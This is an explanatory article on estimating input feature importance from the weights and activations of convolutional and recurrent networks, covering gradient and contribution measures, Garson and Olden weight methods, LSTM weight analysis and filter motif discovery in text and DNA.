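# Estimating input feature importance from internal activations in convolutional and recurrent networks

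## Networks, activations and the meaning of feature importance

Feature importance measures how much each part of an input, called an input feature, mattered to a model's output. The features are pixels for a neural network that classifies photographs, words for one that rates film reviews, and sensor channels, each with a value at every time step, for one that monitors a patient. One way to estimate their importance is to alter the input and see how the output changes. Another is to use the weights the network learned in training and the activations it computes on the way from input to output. Researchers developed many methods of this second kind on convolutional networks, long the standard tool for images, and recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time.

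### What the networks compute

The basic unit of both is the neuron. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive sums alone and turns negative ones into zero:

activation = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + bias)

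A ReLU neuron with weights of 2 and −4 and a bias of 1 has an activation of 3 when its inputs are 3 and 1, because 6 − 4 + 1 = 3. If the second input rises to 2, the sum drops to −1, which the ReLU turns into 0. Small changes to either input then leave the activation at 0. The effect of a weight therefore depends on the input the network is processing, which causes much of the difficulty in interpreting networks. In a classifier, the last layer produces a class score for each class, and a final step converts these scores into probabilities.

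A convolutional network applies the same few weights all over the input. A filter is a small grid of weights, often 3×3, that slides across the image and computes a weighted sum at each position. The resulting grid of activations is called a feature map, or channel. In one dimension, a filter with weights −1 and 1 sliding along the signal 0, 0, 5, 5 produces the feature map 0, 5, 0. The output is nonzero only where the signal jumps, so the filter is a crude edge detector. A layer has many filters and so produces many feature maps, and the next layer's filters slide over those maps instead of the pixels.

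Pooling layers often sit between convolutions and shrink each map. Max pooling keeps the largest activation in each small block, and global average pooling replaces a whole map with its mean. Both discard information about position. For example, max pooling over the map 0, 5, 0 gives 5 but does not record where the jump was.

An activation's receptive field is the part of the input that can affect it. In an example from *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (2021), one 3×3 filter covers 3×3 pixels, a second on top of it covers 5×5, and a third covers 7×7. Larger strides widen the field faster. If the first filter moves two pixels at a time, the third layer covers 11×11. These sizes are upper limits. Luo, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that influence within the field follows a bell curve, and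 that the effective field occupies only a fraction of the theoretical one.

A recurrent network has a different way of gathering context. At each step it combines the new input with a vector left over from the step before, the hidden state:

new hidden state = f(weights × current input + weights × previous hidden state + bias)

A recurrent network uses the same weights at every step. As a simple example, suppose the hidden state is a single number equal to half its old value plus the new input. An input of 8 at the first step, followed by zeros, gives hidden states of 8, 4, 2 and 1, so by the fourth step only an eighth of the early input remains. Something similar happens in real systems. In *Sequential Interpretability*, a review of methods for text and time series, Shickel and Rashidi (2020) point out that early translation networks worked from the last hidden state of the source sentence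 and could "forget" its first words.

The long short-term memory network (LSTM), which Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 1997, is a recurrent network designed to hold information for longer. Besides the hidden state, it carries a second vector, the cell state, as its longer-lived memory. Its gates are values between 0 and 1 that multiply a signal to control how much of it passes. The forget gate controls how much of the old cell state is kept, the input gate controls how much new information is added, and the output gate controls how much of the cell state appears in the hidden state.

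### Four things "important" can mean

Suppose a model computes y = 2a + 0.1b, and the input is a = 0.5 and b = 20, so y = 3. Which feature is more important?

Whether a or b is more important depends on how importance is defined. The gradient, the rate at which the output changes as an input changes slightly, is 2 for a and 0.1 for b, so a is twenty times as important by that measure. But a contributes 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the output of 3, while b contributes 0.1 × 20 = 2, so b is twice as important by contribution. A third measure is how much the output changes when an input is replaced by its average over the data. If b is 20 in every example, replacing it leaves the output unchanged, and a constant also can't carry any information about a target that varies. If a averages 0.2 across the same data, replacing it lowers the output by 0.6, so a is more important by this measure.

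| Meaning of "important" | How to calculate it | a | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output is sensitive to the feature | Gradient | 2 | 0.1 |
| The feature contributed to this output | Gradient × value | 1 | 2 |
| Removing the feature changes the output | Drop when the average replaces the value | 0.6 | 0 |
| The feature carries information about the target | Statistical dependence in the data | Depends on the data | None |

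*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the first two rows with an investment example. A linear model predicts capital in ten years as 1.05 times one investment plus 10 times another, and the investor holds $100,000 of the first and $1,000 of the second. Gradients are the right measure for deciding where to put the next dollar, and they favour the second investment. To explain where the predicted $115,000 comes from, the investor needs the contributions, which show that $105,000 comes from the first.

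In a linear model, a feature's contribution is the gradient times the difference between the feature's value and its value in a reference input, a neutral input used for comparison. The table's second row uses a reference of zero. If it used the average instead, b's contribution would also be zero, and the second and third rows would agree. Researchers often choose a reference without noticing, because many pipelines rescale each feature to have mean zero before training. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that gradient × input then explains departures from the mean, so a variable close to its mean receives almost nothing. For images, a reference of zero means black. That works for white digits on a black background, but it is less clearly suitable for a photograph of a black cat, because black pixels receive a contribution of zero even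 when they are part of the cat.

Sensitivity and contribution still differ in real networks, which aren't linear. Higgs and colleagues trained a small ReLU network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of convection that is a standard example of chaos, and compared several importance methods on it. The signed scores from the sensitivity methods and the gradient × input family were almost uncorrelated, with coefficients between −0.08 and 0.02. When the signs were ignored, the coefficients were at most 0.35. The network was neither convolutional nor recurrent, so the exact numbers may not hold for those designs, but people run the same two calculations on them.

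A network's output can also be insensitive to features that are important. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, applied several methods to a small convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits, using ten images of the digit 0. On the images that the network classified most confidently, the gradients were close to zero nearly everywhere. This does not imply that no pixel mattered, because the final layer had saturated, meaning that its output had flattened out and a small change to any one pixel made almost no difference.

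In text models, each word enters the network as a vector, often of several hundred numbers. To get one contribution per word, analysts multiply each number by its gradient and add up the products. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) calls the gradient alone "sensitivity" and the product "saliency", because a model can be sensitive at a time step where the actual word contributed little to the prediction. Many other papers use "saliency" for the plain gradient, so readers need to check which formula a paper uses.

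Removing features one at a time can miss those that matter only as a group, even though removal seems the most direct of the four meanings of importance. If the output is the larger of two features, both equal to 1, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both takes the output to 0. Ancona and colleagues saw something similar with an image of a handwritten zero. They ranked its pixels once by blanking them one at a time and once by integrated gradients, which adds up gradients along a path from the reference to the input. Then they deleted pixels in the order of each ranking. The one-at-a-time ranking changed the output faster at the start, but after about twenty deletions the integrated gradients ranking had the bigger effect, presumably because it gave high ranks to pixels that mattered only together.

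Unlike the other three, information about the target is a property of the data and exists before anyone trains a network. If two sensors always give identical readings and the target equals that reading, a network may use only the second sensor. The first then has a gradient of zero, contributes nothing, and changes nothing when removed, even though its reading fully determines the target. Raskutti and colleagues work through the case where the network averages the two sensors. Zeroing one sensor then halves the output, but a network retrained without that sensor would predict just as well. They also give the opposite case, in which the target is whether two coin tosses differ. Knowing one toss leaves the target at fifty-fifty, but knowing both determines it. *xplainfi* (2026), which describes an R package for feature importance, makes the same distinction between measures based on prediction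 loss and statistical dependence in general.

Activations and weights are relevant to the first three meanings because they can show what a network did with its inputs. They are not enough on their own to support a claim about the world the data came from.

### From activations back to inputs

Most methods for estimating feature importance from inside a network first record activations or weights, then estimate how much each internal unit matters to the output, and finally map the units back to the input features. Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions*, the documentation of an interpretability library for PyTorch, calls the second step "layer attribution", which measures what each neuron contributes to the output, and the third "neuron attribution", which measures what each input feature contributes to a neuron.

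A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows why all three steps are necessary. Let the inputs be p = 2 and q = 1. One neuron computes ReLU(2p − q) and the other computes ReLU(p + 2q). The class score is 4 times the first activation plus 0.5 times the second.

- **Record.** The activations are 3 and 4, so the second neuron is the more active.
- **Weigh.** The neurons contribute 4 × 3 = 12 and 0.5 × 4 = 2 to a score of 14, so the first neuron matters far more.
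- **Map back.** Through the first neuron, p adds 4 × 4 = 16 and q takes away 4. Through the second, each adds 1. The totals are 17 for p and −3 for q.

Feature q pushed the score down, but an analyst who stopped after recording would have picked the second neuron, seen that its largest weight is on q, and named q as the important feature.

Mapping back was easy in that example because each neuron was connected directly to the inputs, with one weight for each input. The same is true in the first layer of any network, and Shickel and Rashidi observe that analysts usually inspect weights only there, whereas they read activations at any depth. In later layers, a neuron's weights apply to the outputs of other neurons. A pixel affects the neuron through many paths, each passing through ReLUs that may be on or off for a given image, and pooling discards positions along the way. A common shortcut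 for convolutional networks is to enlarge a late feature map to the size of the image and overlay it on the image. This treats each cell of the map as representing the patch beneath it, although the cell's receptive field may be much larger than that patch.

In a recurrent network, each number in the last hidden state combines information from all the steps so far. The network applies the same weights at every step, so an analyst can't determine from the weights alone which step was responsible for that number. LSTM gates make this harder by multiplying signals together, so an early word's contribution depends on gate values that later words helped to set.

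Some methods combine the weighing and the mapping. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (2018) defines the "conductance" of a hidden neuron as the part of an input feature's attribution that flows through that neuron. Summing a neuron's conductance over all input features gives the neuron's importance. In the small network above, the first neuron's conductances of 16 and −4 sum to an importance of 12.

### One prediction or many

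All the numbers so far measure local importance, which is importance to the prediction for a single input. Global importance is importance across a dataset, and it is usually computed by averaging the local values. Positive and negative values can cancel in this average, so a feature that adds 5 to the score in half the examples and subtracts 5 in the other half has an average contribution of zero. Averaging the absolute values gives 5, but no longer shows whether the feature raised or lowered the score. Ancona and colleagues use the terms differently, calling gradients "local" and contributions "global" even when both concern the same single input.

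### Why look inside at all

Anyone who can run a model can delete features and watch the output, so using internal readings needs some justification. The most solid one is that they take less computation. According to Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix*, a gradient takes one forward and one backward pass per example, while ablation, which replaces features with a reference value, takes a forward pass for every feature. Ablating a 224×224 image one pixel at a time therefore takes 50,176 passes. Blanking patches instead of single pixels takes fewer passes but changes the result. In one example from Ancona and colleagues, the importance map centred on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were large.

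Whoever trained the network has its weights and can record any activation with almost no extra computation. An outsider who can only send inputs to a commercial service and read its outputs has neither weights nor gradients, and so must estimate feature importance by altering the input.

Feature importance can also help with debugging. A classifier of chest scans might score well because one hospital prints a label in the corner of its images, and testing it on more scans from that hospital would not reveal the problem. An importance map might reveal it if the map is faithful, meaning that it matches what the network actually used. Higgs and colleagues knew the true equations behind their data, which is rare. Their network's forecasts of the Lorenz system explained 99.99% of the variance in held-out data, but its sensitivities and contributions could stray furthest from the correct physical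 values where its forecasts were best.

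## Ranking inputs by first-layer weights and activations

First-layer weights connect directly to the input features, so an analyst can use them to produce one global ranking of the features without gradients or example inputs. The best-known formulas date from the 1990s and early 2000s and suit networks with a single hidden layer, but researchers still use them. For example, *A novel MOF-based electrochemical sensor for simultaneous quantification of nitrophenols* (2025) uses Garson's algorithm (1991) to compare how much two electrical currents matter for measuring each of two chemicals.

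### Garson's shares and Olden's products

Garson's algorithm treats importance as a share. It works out what fraction of each hidden unit's total weight belongs to each input, then adds up those fractions over all the units:

Garson score of input i = sum over units j of |wᵢⱼvⱼ| / (|w₁ⱼvⱼ| + … + |wₙⱼvⱼ|)

Here wᵢⱼ is the weight from input i to hidden unit j, and vⱼ is the weight from that unit to the output. The rationale given in *Survival prediction models since liver transplantation* is that an input with larger weights passes on a stronger signal. Because the formula uses absolute values, the score doesn't show whether an input raises or lowers the output.

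Olden and Jackson's connection weight method keeps the signs and doesn't divide:

Olden score of input i = wᵢ₁v₁ + wᵢ₂v₂ + … + wᵢₘvₘ

Garson's algorithm and Olden's method can rank the same inputs in opposite orders. Suppose input A has a weight of 3 to each of two hidden units, input B has weights of 1 and −1, and the units' weights to the output are 1 and −1. Input A has three quarters of the absolute weight into each unit, so Garson's algorithm assigns 75% of the importance to A and 25% to B. Olden's method gives A a score of 3 × 1 + 3 × (−1) = 0 and B a score of 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2.

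If the hidden units are linear, Olden's answer is correct, because the output is (3a + b) − (3a − b) = 2b and a cancels out. *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks* (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020) shows that with linear units the connection weights are the coefficients of a linear regression.

With ReLU units, Olden's score of zero for a is wrong. The output is ReLU(3a + b) − ReLU(3a − b). If b is 0.5, the output is 1 when a is 1, but 0 when a is −1, because both units are off. Input a controls whether b has any effect, so Garson's high score for a is more accurate. This is partly luck, since Garson's score for a is also 75% in the linear network, where a has no effect.

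In *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, Olden, Joy and Death (2004) tested both methods, among others, on simulated data with a known correct ranking. The connection weight rankings had an average similarity of 0.92 to the true ones. The other methods scored between 0.28 and 0.74, and Garson's algorithm, the one ecologists used most, scored lowest. These figures depend on the relationships simulated. Connection weights would do less well on data in which some inputs act mainly as switches, like a in the example.

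Another problem with Garson's algorithm is that vⱼ cancels in the formula above, because it appears in the numerator and in every term of the denominator. A hidden unit that barely affects the output then counts as much as one that dominates it. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* explicitly cancels vⱼ, leaving a formula that contains only input weights. Other papers, such as *Prediction of phenolic compounds and glucose content from dilute inorganic acid pretreatment*, use a version that multiplies each unit's shares by |vⱼ|.

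The choice of version can change the result substantially. Suppose one unit has 90% of its input weight on a and an output weight of 0.01, while another has 90% on b and an output weight of 10. The version that cancels |vⱼ| gives each input 50%, but the version that keeps it gives b about 90%. Both versions are called "Garson", so readers need to check the formula.

Neither method extends easily to deep networks. A 1997 method by Gedeon uses the weights of the first two hidden layers, a choice that *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) attributes to simplicity and speed. Multiplying weights through more layers is possible, but *Variable selection with false discovery rate control in deep neural networks* (2019) argues that it is unlikely to work well. Weights alone don't show which ReLU units are active, and an inactive unit contributes nothing to the next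 layer, however large its outgoing weights.

### Units of measurement

The size of a weight also depends on the units of its input. Suppose a flood model takes rainfall in metres, with a weight of 2. A day with 0.05 metres of rain adds 0.1 to the hidden unit's sum. If an engineer switches to millimetres, the weight has to become 0.002 to keep the predictions the same, since 50 × 0.002 is still 0.1. Garson's and Olden's methods would now rank rainfall much lower, because its weight is a thousandth of what it was. The gradient shrinks by the same factor, but gradient × value doesn't change.

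The usual way to make first-layer weights comparable is to rescale every input before training. *engGNN* (2026), a disease classifier for molecular data, does this by standardising each input, then ranks the inputs by summing their absolute first-layer weights. *MOTGNN* (2025) uses a similar sum to pick out biomarkers. Both are graph networks, not convolutional or recurrent ones, but the scaling problem is the same for any first layer.

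Even after rescaling, the ranking depends on the method the analyst chose. Standardising divides a feature by its standard deviation, while min-max scaling divides it by its range. Rainfall is near zero on most days and very high on a few, so its range is many times its standard deviation. For the same model, rainfall's weight is therefore much larger under min-max scaling, which alone can move it up the ranking. A network retrained on rescaled data may also learn something different, because training starts from small random weights and often penalises large ones.

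### Do large weights matter more?

Even when inputs are on comparable scales, a large weight may have little effect, and an input may have a large weight only because it cancels noise in another input. In *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026) set individual weights to zero one at a time throughout convolutional networks, not just in the first layer. They ranked the weights by the resulting change in accuracy and compared this with a ranking by size. The top 10% of each ranking had at most about 25% of their members in common, versus the roughly 10% expected from unrelated rankings.

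Part of this low overlap may be noise, because removing one weight from a large network changes few predictions. The largest weights clearly mattered as a group, since some ways of disturbing the top 10% cut accuracy by 45–80%, compared with 3–7% for randomly chosen weights. Chen and colleagues also retrained the network after removing weights, and found that the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%.

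How well weights indicate importance also seems to depend on network size. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) reports that in networks only just large enough for their task, the size of a neuron's weights did not determine how much it contributed. The correlation between the two rose as the networks gained spare neurons. Penalties on large weights strengthened it further by pushing unneeded weights towards zero. A weight ranking is therefore more believable for a large network trained with such a penalty than for a small one trained without it.

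### How much the weights change in training

De Sá (2019), in *Variance-based Feature Importance in Neural Networks*, uses the history of the weights as well as their final values. The assumption is that the weights on an important input change more during training. The method records the first-layer weights after each pass through the training data and calculates:

score of input i = sum over units j of variance(wᵢⱼ during training) × |final wᵢⱼ|

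It then rescales the scores so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. An input with a score of 0 ranked last, but the network may still have used it.

For example, a weight that goes 0, 1, 2 over three passes has a variance of 1 and a final size of 2, so it adds 2 to its input's score. A weight that starts at 2 and stays there adds nothing, although the finished network uses the two inputs equally strongly. Random starting values can therefore affect the ranking. Scaling can too, because multiplying a weight's value by 10 at every pass multiplies its variance by 100 and its contribution to the score by 1,000.

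On several standard datasets, the scores correlated highly with importance scores from random forests, a type of model made of many decision trees. This is encouraging, but a random forest may rely on different features than the network does, so the scores could match the forest's and still be wrong about the network. Unlike the other methods here, this one requires recording the weights during training, so it doesn't work on a network that someone else has already trained. *neural-feature-importance*, a Python package from June 2025, does the recording for Keras and PyTorch.

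### Activation potentials

Multiplying weights by actual input values avoids the problem with units. For a positive weight, *Visual Neural Decomposition to Explain Multivariate Data Sets* (2020) multiplies the weight by the input's average value over the examples in which the hidden unit contributes. An input that is usually near zero therefore ranks low even if its weight is large.

Roy, Murty and Mohan (2015), in *Feature Selection using Deep Neural Networks*, developed a fuller version. They start from a unit's activation potential, which is its weighted sum, bias included, before the ReLU. The method then has four steps:

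1. Give input i a part of unit j's potential: aᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ, where xᵢ is the input's value and bⱼ is the unit's bias.
2. Average the absolute value of that part over the training examples to get pᵢⱼ.
3. Divide by the total for the unit: cᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼ / (p₁ⱼ + … + pₙⱼ).
4. Set negative values of cᵢⱼ to zero and add up the rest over all the hidden units.

Step 1 adds the whole bias to every input's part, so with N inputs, the parts sum to the unit's potential plus (N − 1) times the bias. For example, if a unit has weights 2 and −1 and a bias of 1, a training example with inputs (1, 2) gives parts of 3 and −1, which sum to 2, while the potential is 1. A second training example with inputs (3, 0) gives parts of 7 and 1, which sum to 8, while the potential is 7. The second input is zero there, but its part is still 1 because of the bias.

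The error grows with the number of inputs. With the 426 features that Roy and colleagues used, the parts of a unit with a potential of 2 and a bias of 0.1 would sum to 44.5 instead of 2. Adding the same bias to every part doesn't change the order of the inputs within a unit, but it can change a part's sign, and step 4 sets negative values to zero. As a result, a positive bias can give credit to an input that lowered the unit's potential, and a negative bias can remove credit from an input that raised it. Leaving the bias out of step 1 would fix this.

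Step 3 is also ambiguous. The text describes potentials averaged over the training data, but the formula has no average in the numerator. If an analyst averages before clipping and the inputs have a mean of zero, the wᵢⱼxᵢ terms average to zero, leaving only the bias, and every input gets the same score. For the method to work on standardised data, the clipping in step 4 must come before any averaging.

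The method also ignores everything after the first layer, so an input gets credit for activating a hidden unit even if that unit has no effect on the output.

Roy and colleagues tested the method on KTH, a collection of about 600 short videos of people walking, jogging, running, boxing, waving and clapping. The inputs were not pixels but 426 measurements of how tracked points in the video moved and what surrounded them. A fully connected network with three hidden layers learned to recognise the action. They ranked the measurements, then trained new networks on subsets of them:

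| Inputs | Accuracy, three hidden layers (%) |
|---|---|
| All 426 features | 89.57 |
| Top 100 | 89.57 |
| Top 30 | 93.93 |
| 30 principal components | 79.22 |
| Last 30 | 70.41 |

Principal components are combinations of features that preserve as much of the data's variance as possible, whether or not that variance helps tell the actions apart. The gap of more than 23 points between the top 30 and the last 30 is good evidence that the ranking is informative.

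The improvement over the full set is harder to interpret because the networks also differed in size. The original network had 1,000 units in each hidden layer and 2.4 million parameters, while the network for the top 30 had 100 units in each layer and about 24,000 parameters. The smaller network may have done better because it was less prone to overfitting. Training a narrow network on all 426 features would have shown whether the improvement came from the network's size or from the choice of features.

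Roy and colleagues also didn't test a random set of 30 features. Even the lowest-ranked features scored well above the roughly 17% expected from guessing among six actions, so they held a lot of information, and a random set might have done well too. Retraining on the chosen features shows only that they are enough for the task, not that the original network relied on them.

### First layers of convolutional networks

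In a convolutional network, first-layer weights can rank input channels but not positions. A 3×3 filter on a colour image has 27 weights, nine each for red, green and blue. Adding up the magnitudes of each colour's weights over all the filters gives a score for that colour. This method can't score individual pixels, because each filter applies the same 27 weights across the whole image.

Channel scores are more useful for sensor data, where each channel is a separate instrument. Romani, Paissan and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit modelling of subject dependency in BCI decoding*, trained three small convolutional networks to detect from eight scalp electrodes whether a person had just seen a target. They scored each electrode by summing the squares of its weights in the first convolutional layer, after rescaling every channel. Some electrodes ranked consistently across the three networks.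 This is some evidence for the scores, but a ranking can be consistent without matching what the networks use, and Romani and colleagues did not report removing electrodes to check. The method also requires separate weights for each electrode. If a filter slides across the electrodes as well as across time, the electrodes share the same weights and can't be scored separately.

The sum of squares also doesn't account for how the weights in a filter combine. A filter with weights −1 and 1 responds only to changes in its input. If a faulty sensor always reads 5, the filter's output is always 0, yet the sensor gets a score of 2. Multiplying the weights by the input values helps only if the analyst then adds the products with their signs, so that −5 and 5 cancel.

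Using input values makes it possible to distinguish positions again. A 3×3 filter that moves one pixel at a time covers each pixel away from the edge in nine placements. At each placement, the pixel contributes its value times the matching weight to the potential. An analyst can add these nine contributions to score the pixel, but the score still covers only the first layer.

Some designers build the network so that weights in later layers are easier to interpret. *ProtoTSNet* (2025), a convolutional classifier for time series, processes small groups of input channels separately, then mixes the results with a layer of 1×1 convolutions. It scores a channel's importance by adding up the mixing weights of every group that contains the channel. Channels that always appear in the same groups therefore get the same score, even if the network uses only one of them.

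### First layers of recurrent networks

A recurrent network reuses its input weights at every time step, so they can rank sensor channels but not time steps. Gradients can rank both. *Sensitivity based Neural Networks Explanations* (Horel, Mison and colleagues, 2018) gives one formula that averages squared gradients for each variable and another that does so for each time lag.

An LSTM has four sets of input weights: one for each of its three gates, and one for the new values it may add to the cell state. In *Decoding Working Memory Load from EEG with LSTM Networks*, Goldstein, Hu and Ding (2019) examined the four sets separately. They trained LSTMs to detect from 128 scalp electrodes whether a person was remembering two letters or six, and mapped each electrode's average absolute weight for each gate. Then they shuffled the time steps and trained again. With shuffled steps, the forget gate's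 weights were generally smaller and the input gate's were larger.

The recurrent weights, which carry the hidden state from one step to the next, were also larger with the order intact. Goldstein and colleagues left them out of the maps because they connect LSTM units to each other, not to electrodes. The maps therefore omit part of what the network learned about timing. An activation-potential method also omits it, because it can't divide the previous hidden state's contribution to the sum among the earlier inputs.

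*DeepLINK-T* (Zuo, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) uses LSTM weights without relying on their absolute size, by comparing each input feature with a "knockoff", an artificial copy that has the same statistical relationships with the other features but carries no extra information about the target. The network trains on both, and each feature starts with the same weights as its knockoff. For each feature and each knockoff, the method multiplies the weights along the path to the output through each of the LSTM's four sets of input weights, then combines the four products into one importance value. A feature's final score is the square of its importance value minus the square of its knockoff's.

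The knockoffs also provide a cutoff. A useless feature is as likely to score below zero as above it, so the number of strongly negative scores estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are false. If 20 features score above some value and 4 score below its negative, about 4 of the 20 are probably false discoveries, a rate of 20%. In simulations with a 20% limit on this rate, the method stayed within the limit when the networks had trained long enough. The products still leave out the recurrent weights and treat gates as adding to the signal, although gates multiply it. But these simplifications affect a feature and its knockoff alike, so the comparison between them can still be fair.

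Plain LSTM weights have no such control, and they can give very different rankings from other measures. *A Multi-Timestep LSTM Ensemble regressor for Enhanced Short-Term Runoff Prediction* (Saadatfar, Eshghi and Behdani, 2026) forecasts the flow of a river in northwest Iran and ranks 17 inputs in three ways: by the loss of accuracy without each input, by the average size of the gradient, and by the LSTM's input weights.

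| Input | Rank by loss of accuracy | Rank by gradient | Rank by LSTM weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average flow over three days | 1 | 2 | 15 |
| Variability of flow over three days | 2 | 1 | 11 |
| Previous day's flow | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Rainfall in the first zone | 8 | 15 | 1 |

Over all 17 inputs, the weight ranking had a rank correlation of about −0.5 with the accuracy ranking, while the accuracy and gradient rankings had a correlation of about 0.4. Saadatfar and colleagues used min-max scaling, which tends to inflate the weights on rainfall. This can't fully explain the disagreement, because the scaling inflates the gradient by the same factor and the gradient ranking still put rainfall in the first zone 15th. The later parts of the network probably cancelled or weakened most of what those large weights passed on. Nobody knows the true ranking for this river, but the accuracy and gradient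 rankings both put the three measures of recent flow at the top, as one would expect for a forecast of the next day's flow.

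## Finding the input patterns that convolutional filters detect

The weights of a convolutional filter are hard to interpret on their own, but running data through the filter shows what it responds to. The usual procedure has four steps:

1. Run a dataset through the network and record the filter's activation at every position.
2. Choose a cutoff, such as half of the filter's highest activation, and keep the positions above it.
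3. Cut out the patch of input behind each of those activations.
4. Summarise what the patches have in common.

With photographs, the last step is subjective because a person has to look at the patches and decide what they show, such as fur. With text and DNA, an analyst can count exactly how often each word or letter appears in the patches. Step 3 is simplest in the first layer, before any pooling.

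### Word patterns in text

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, studied networks with one convolutional layer that classify reviews as positive or negative. Each filter scores every phrase of a fixed length, either two, three or four words. Max pooling keeps only the filter's highest score in the review, and the last layer combines these scores using a weight for each filter and class. Since only one phrase's score per filter reaches the last layer, the phrases behind a prediction are easy to list.

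Many phrases on that list are irrelevant, because pooling selects the highest-scoring phrase even when nothing in the review resembles the filter's pattern. In one positive product review, a filter that counted towards the negative class gave its highest score to "good protection".

Jacovi and colleagues therefore looked for a threshold for each filter. They assigned the filter to the class for which it had the largest weight, then found the lowest score above which at least 75% of the filter's pooled scores came from reviews that the network put in that class. To test the thresholds, they set every score below its filter's threshold to zero. On a set of about 10,000 short film reviews, this removed about 44% of the pooled scores and slightly improved the network's performance. One filter lost 99.99% of its scores, so that filter was unnecessary.

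*Sequential Learning of Convolutional Features for Effective Text Classification* (2019) questions whether large activations mark important phrases. When pooling kept the second-highest, third-highest or a lower activation instead of the highest, performance varied with no clear pattern. But a network trained with a different pooling rule can learn different filters, so this result doesn't contradict the thresholds, which Jacovi and colleagues tested on already trained networks.

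They also split each phrase's score into one part per word. One filter gave "is extremely useful" a score of 2.3 + 3.24 + 3.96 = 9.5, but gave "is not useful" only 2.3 − 3.4 + 3.96 = 2.86. The filter gives high scores to praise and lower scores to phrases with "not" in the middle position. An analyst who looked only at its top phrases would miss the effect of "not", because phrases with "not" in that position score too low to be among them.

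Word scores can also be used to construct the phrase that a filter would score highest, without running the network on any data. For one filter, this phrase is "poorly displaying landfill", which scores 10.28, while the highest-scoring phrase in real reviews is "poorly designed junk", at 7.31. On average, the highest-scoring real phrases scored 30% less than the highest-scoring possible ones. The weights on words that never occur together are partly accidental, so patches of real data are a better guide to what the filter does in practice.

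### Motifs in DNA

Proteins called transcription factors help switch genes on and off by attaching to DNA at short, characteristic sequences known as motifs. A convolutional network receives DNA as four input channels, one for each of the letters A, C, G and T, with a 1 in the channel of the letter present at each position and 0 in the others. A first-layer filter can then detect a motif.

*Basset* (Kelley, Snoek and Rinn, 2016) trained a network on about two million sites to predict whether a 600-letter stretch of DNA is accessible to proteins in each of 164 cell types. For each of the network's 300 first-layer filters, it collected the patches that activated the filter to more than half its maximum and counted the letters at each position.

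Suppose the patches for a three-letter filter are GTG, GTG, GTA and CTG. The first position is 75% G and 25% C, the second is always T, and the third is 75% G and 25% A. A common measure of how specific each position is, in bits, is its information content:

information content = 2 + sum over letters of p × log₂ p

Here p is the letter's share of the patches. The second position has 2 bits, the other two have about 1.2 each, and a position with equal numbers of all four letters would have 0 bits.

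Kelley and colleagues then compared each filter's motif with a database of motifs known from laboratory experiments, and 45% of the filters had a significant match. Twelve filters covered overlapping parts and variants of the 19-letter motif of CTCF, a protein that helps organise the genome's structure.

They also compared one prediction involving these filters with experimental data. At a site linked to the skin condition vitiligo, some people have a T in their DNA and others have a C. The C version creates a pattern that the CTCF filters recognise, and it raises the predicted probability of accessibility in embryonic stem cells from 0.8% to 73%. Existing measurements of CTCF binding covered 88 cell types. Eleven showed significant binding at this site, and all 11 had the C version. This is good evidence that the filters had learned something real about CTCF, but it covers only one site,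 which Kelley and colleagues picked from among the highest-scoring ones.

### Why many filters learn only part of a motif

More than half of the filters in *Basset* had no significant match. *Predicting regulatory variants using a dense epigenomic mapped CNN model* (2020) reports lower match rates, 36% and 37.7%, for two networks with 300 filters each, and suggests that the unmatched filters represent new motifs. They could also represent fragments of known ones.

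Koo and Eddy (2019), in *Representation learning of genomic sequence motifs with convolutional neural networks*, investigated this with a planted-feature test. They generated 25,000 random sequences of 200 letters and inserted one to five motifs into each, chosen from the motifs of 12 transcription factors. They then trained networks with two convolutional layers to predict which motifs each sequence contained. They varied the block size in the first pooling layer and adjusted the second so that the final layers always received the same number of inputs. The table shows how well each network predicted, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and how many of its 30 first-layer filters matched a motif.

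| First pooling size | Prediction score (AUC) | Filters matching any known motif | Filters matching a planted motif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no pooling) | 0.972 | 24% | 1% |
| 4 | 0.955 | 45% | 13% |
| 10 | 0.964 | 99% | 97% |
| 25 | 0.973 | 99% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.958 | 89% | 88% |

Pooling has this effect because it determines whether the second layer can assemble a motif from pieces. Suppose one filter detects CAC and another detects GTG. With little pooling, the second layer can distinguish CACGTG from GTGCAC by the order of the two activations, so the first layer doesn't have to learn either full sequence. If pooling covers blocks of 20 letters, both activations usually fall in the same block and their order is lost. The network can then predict well only if individual first-layer filters learn whole motifs.

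Koo and Eddy confirmed this explanation by changing the second layer instead. When its filters were only one position wide, and so couldn't combine neighbouring activations, 75% of the first-layer filters matched planted motifs even with a pooling size of 2. In the network without first-layer pooling, 85% of the second-layer filters matched planted motifs, so that network was learning whole motifs in its second layer.

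First-layer filter width mattered less than pooling. Filters nine letters wide behaved much like filters 19 letters wide, mostly matching planted motifs with a pooling size of 25 but rarely with a size of 4. Filters three letters wide were too short to hold a motif, and with a pooling size of 50 the second layer couldn't assemble one either, so the prediction score fell to 0.65.

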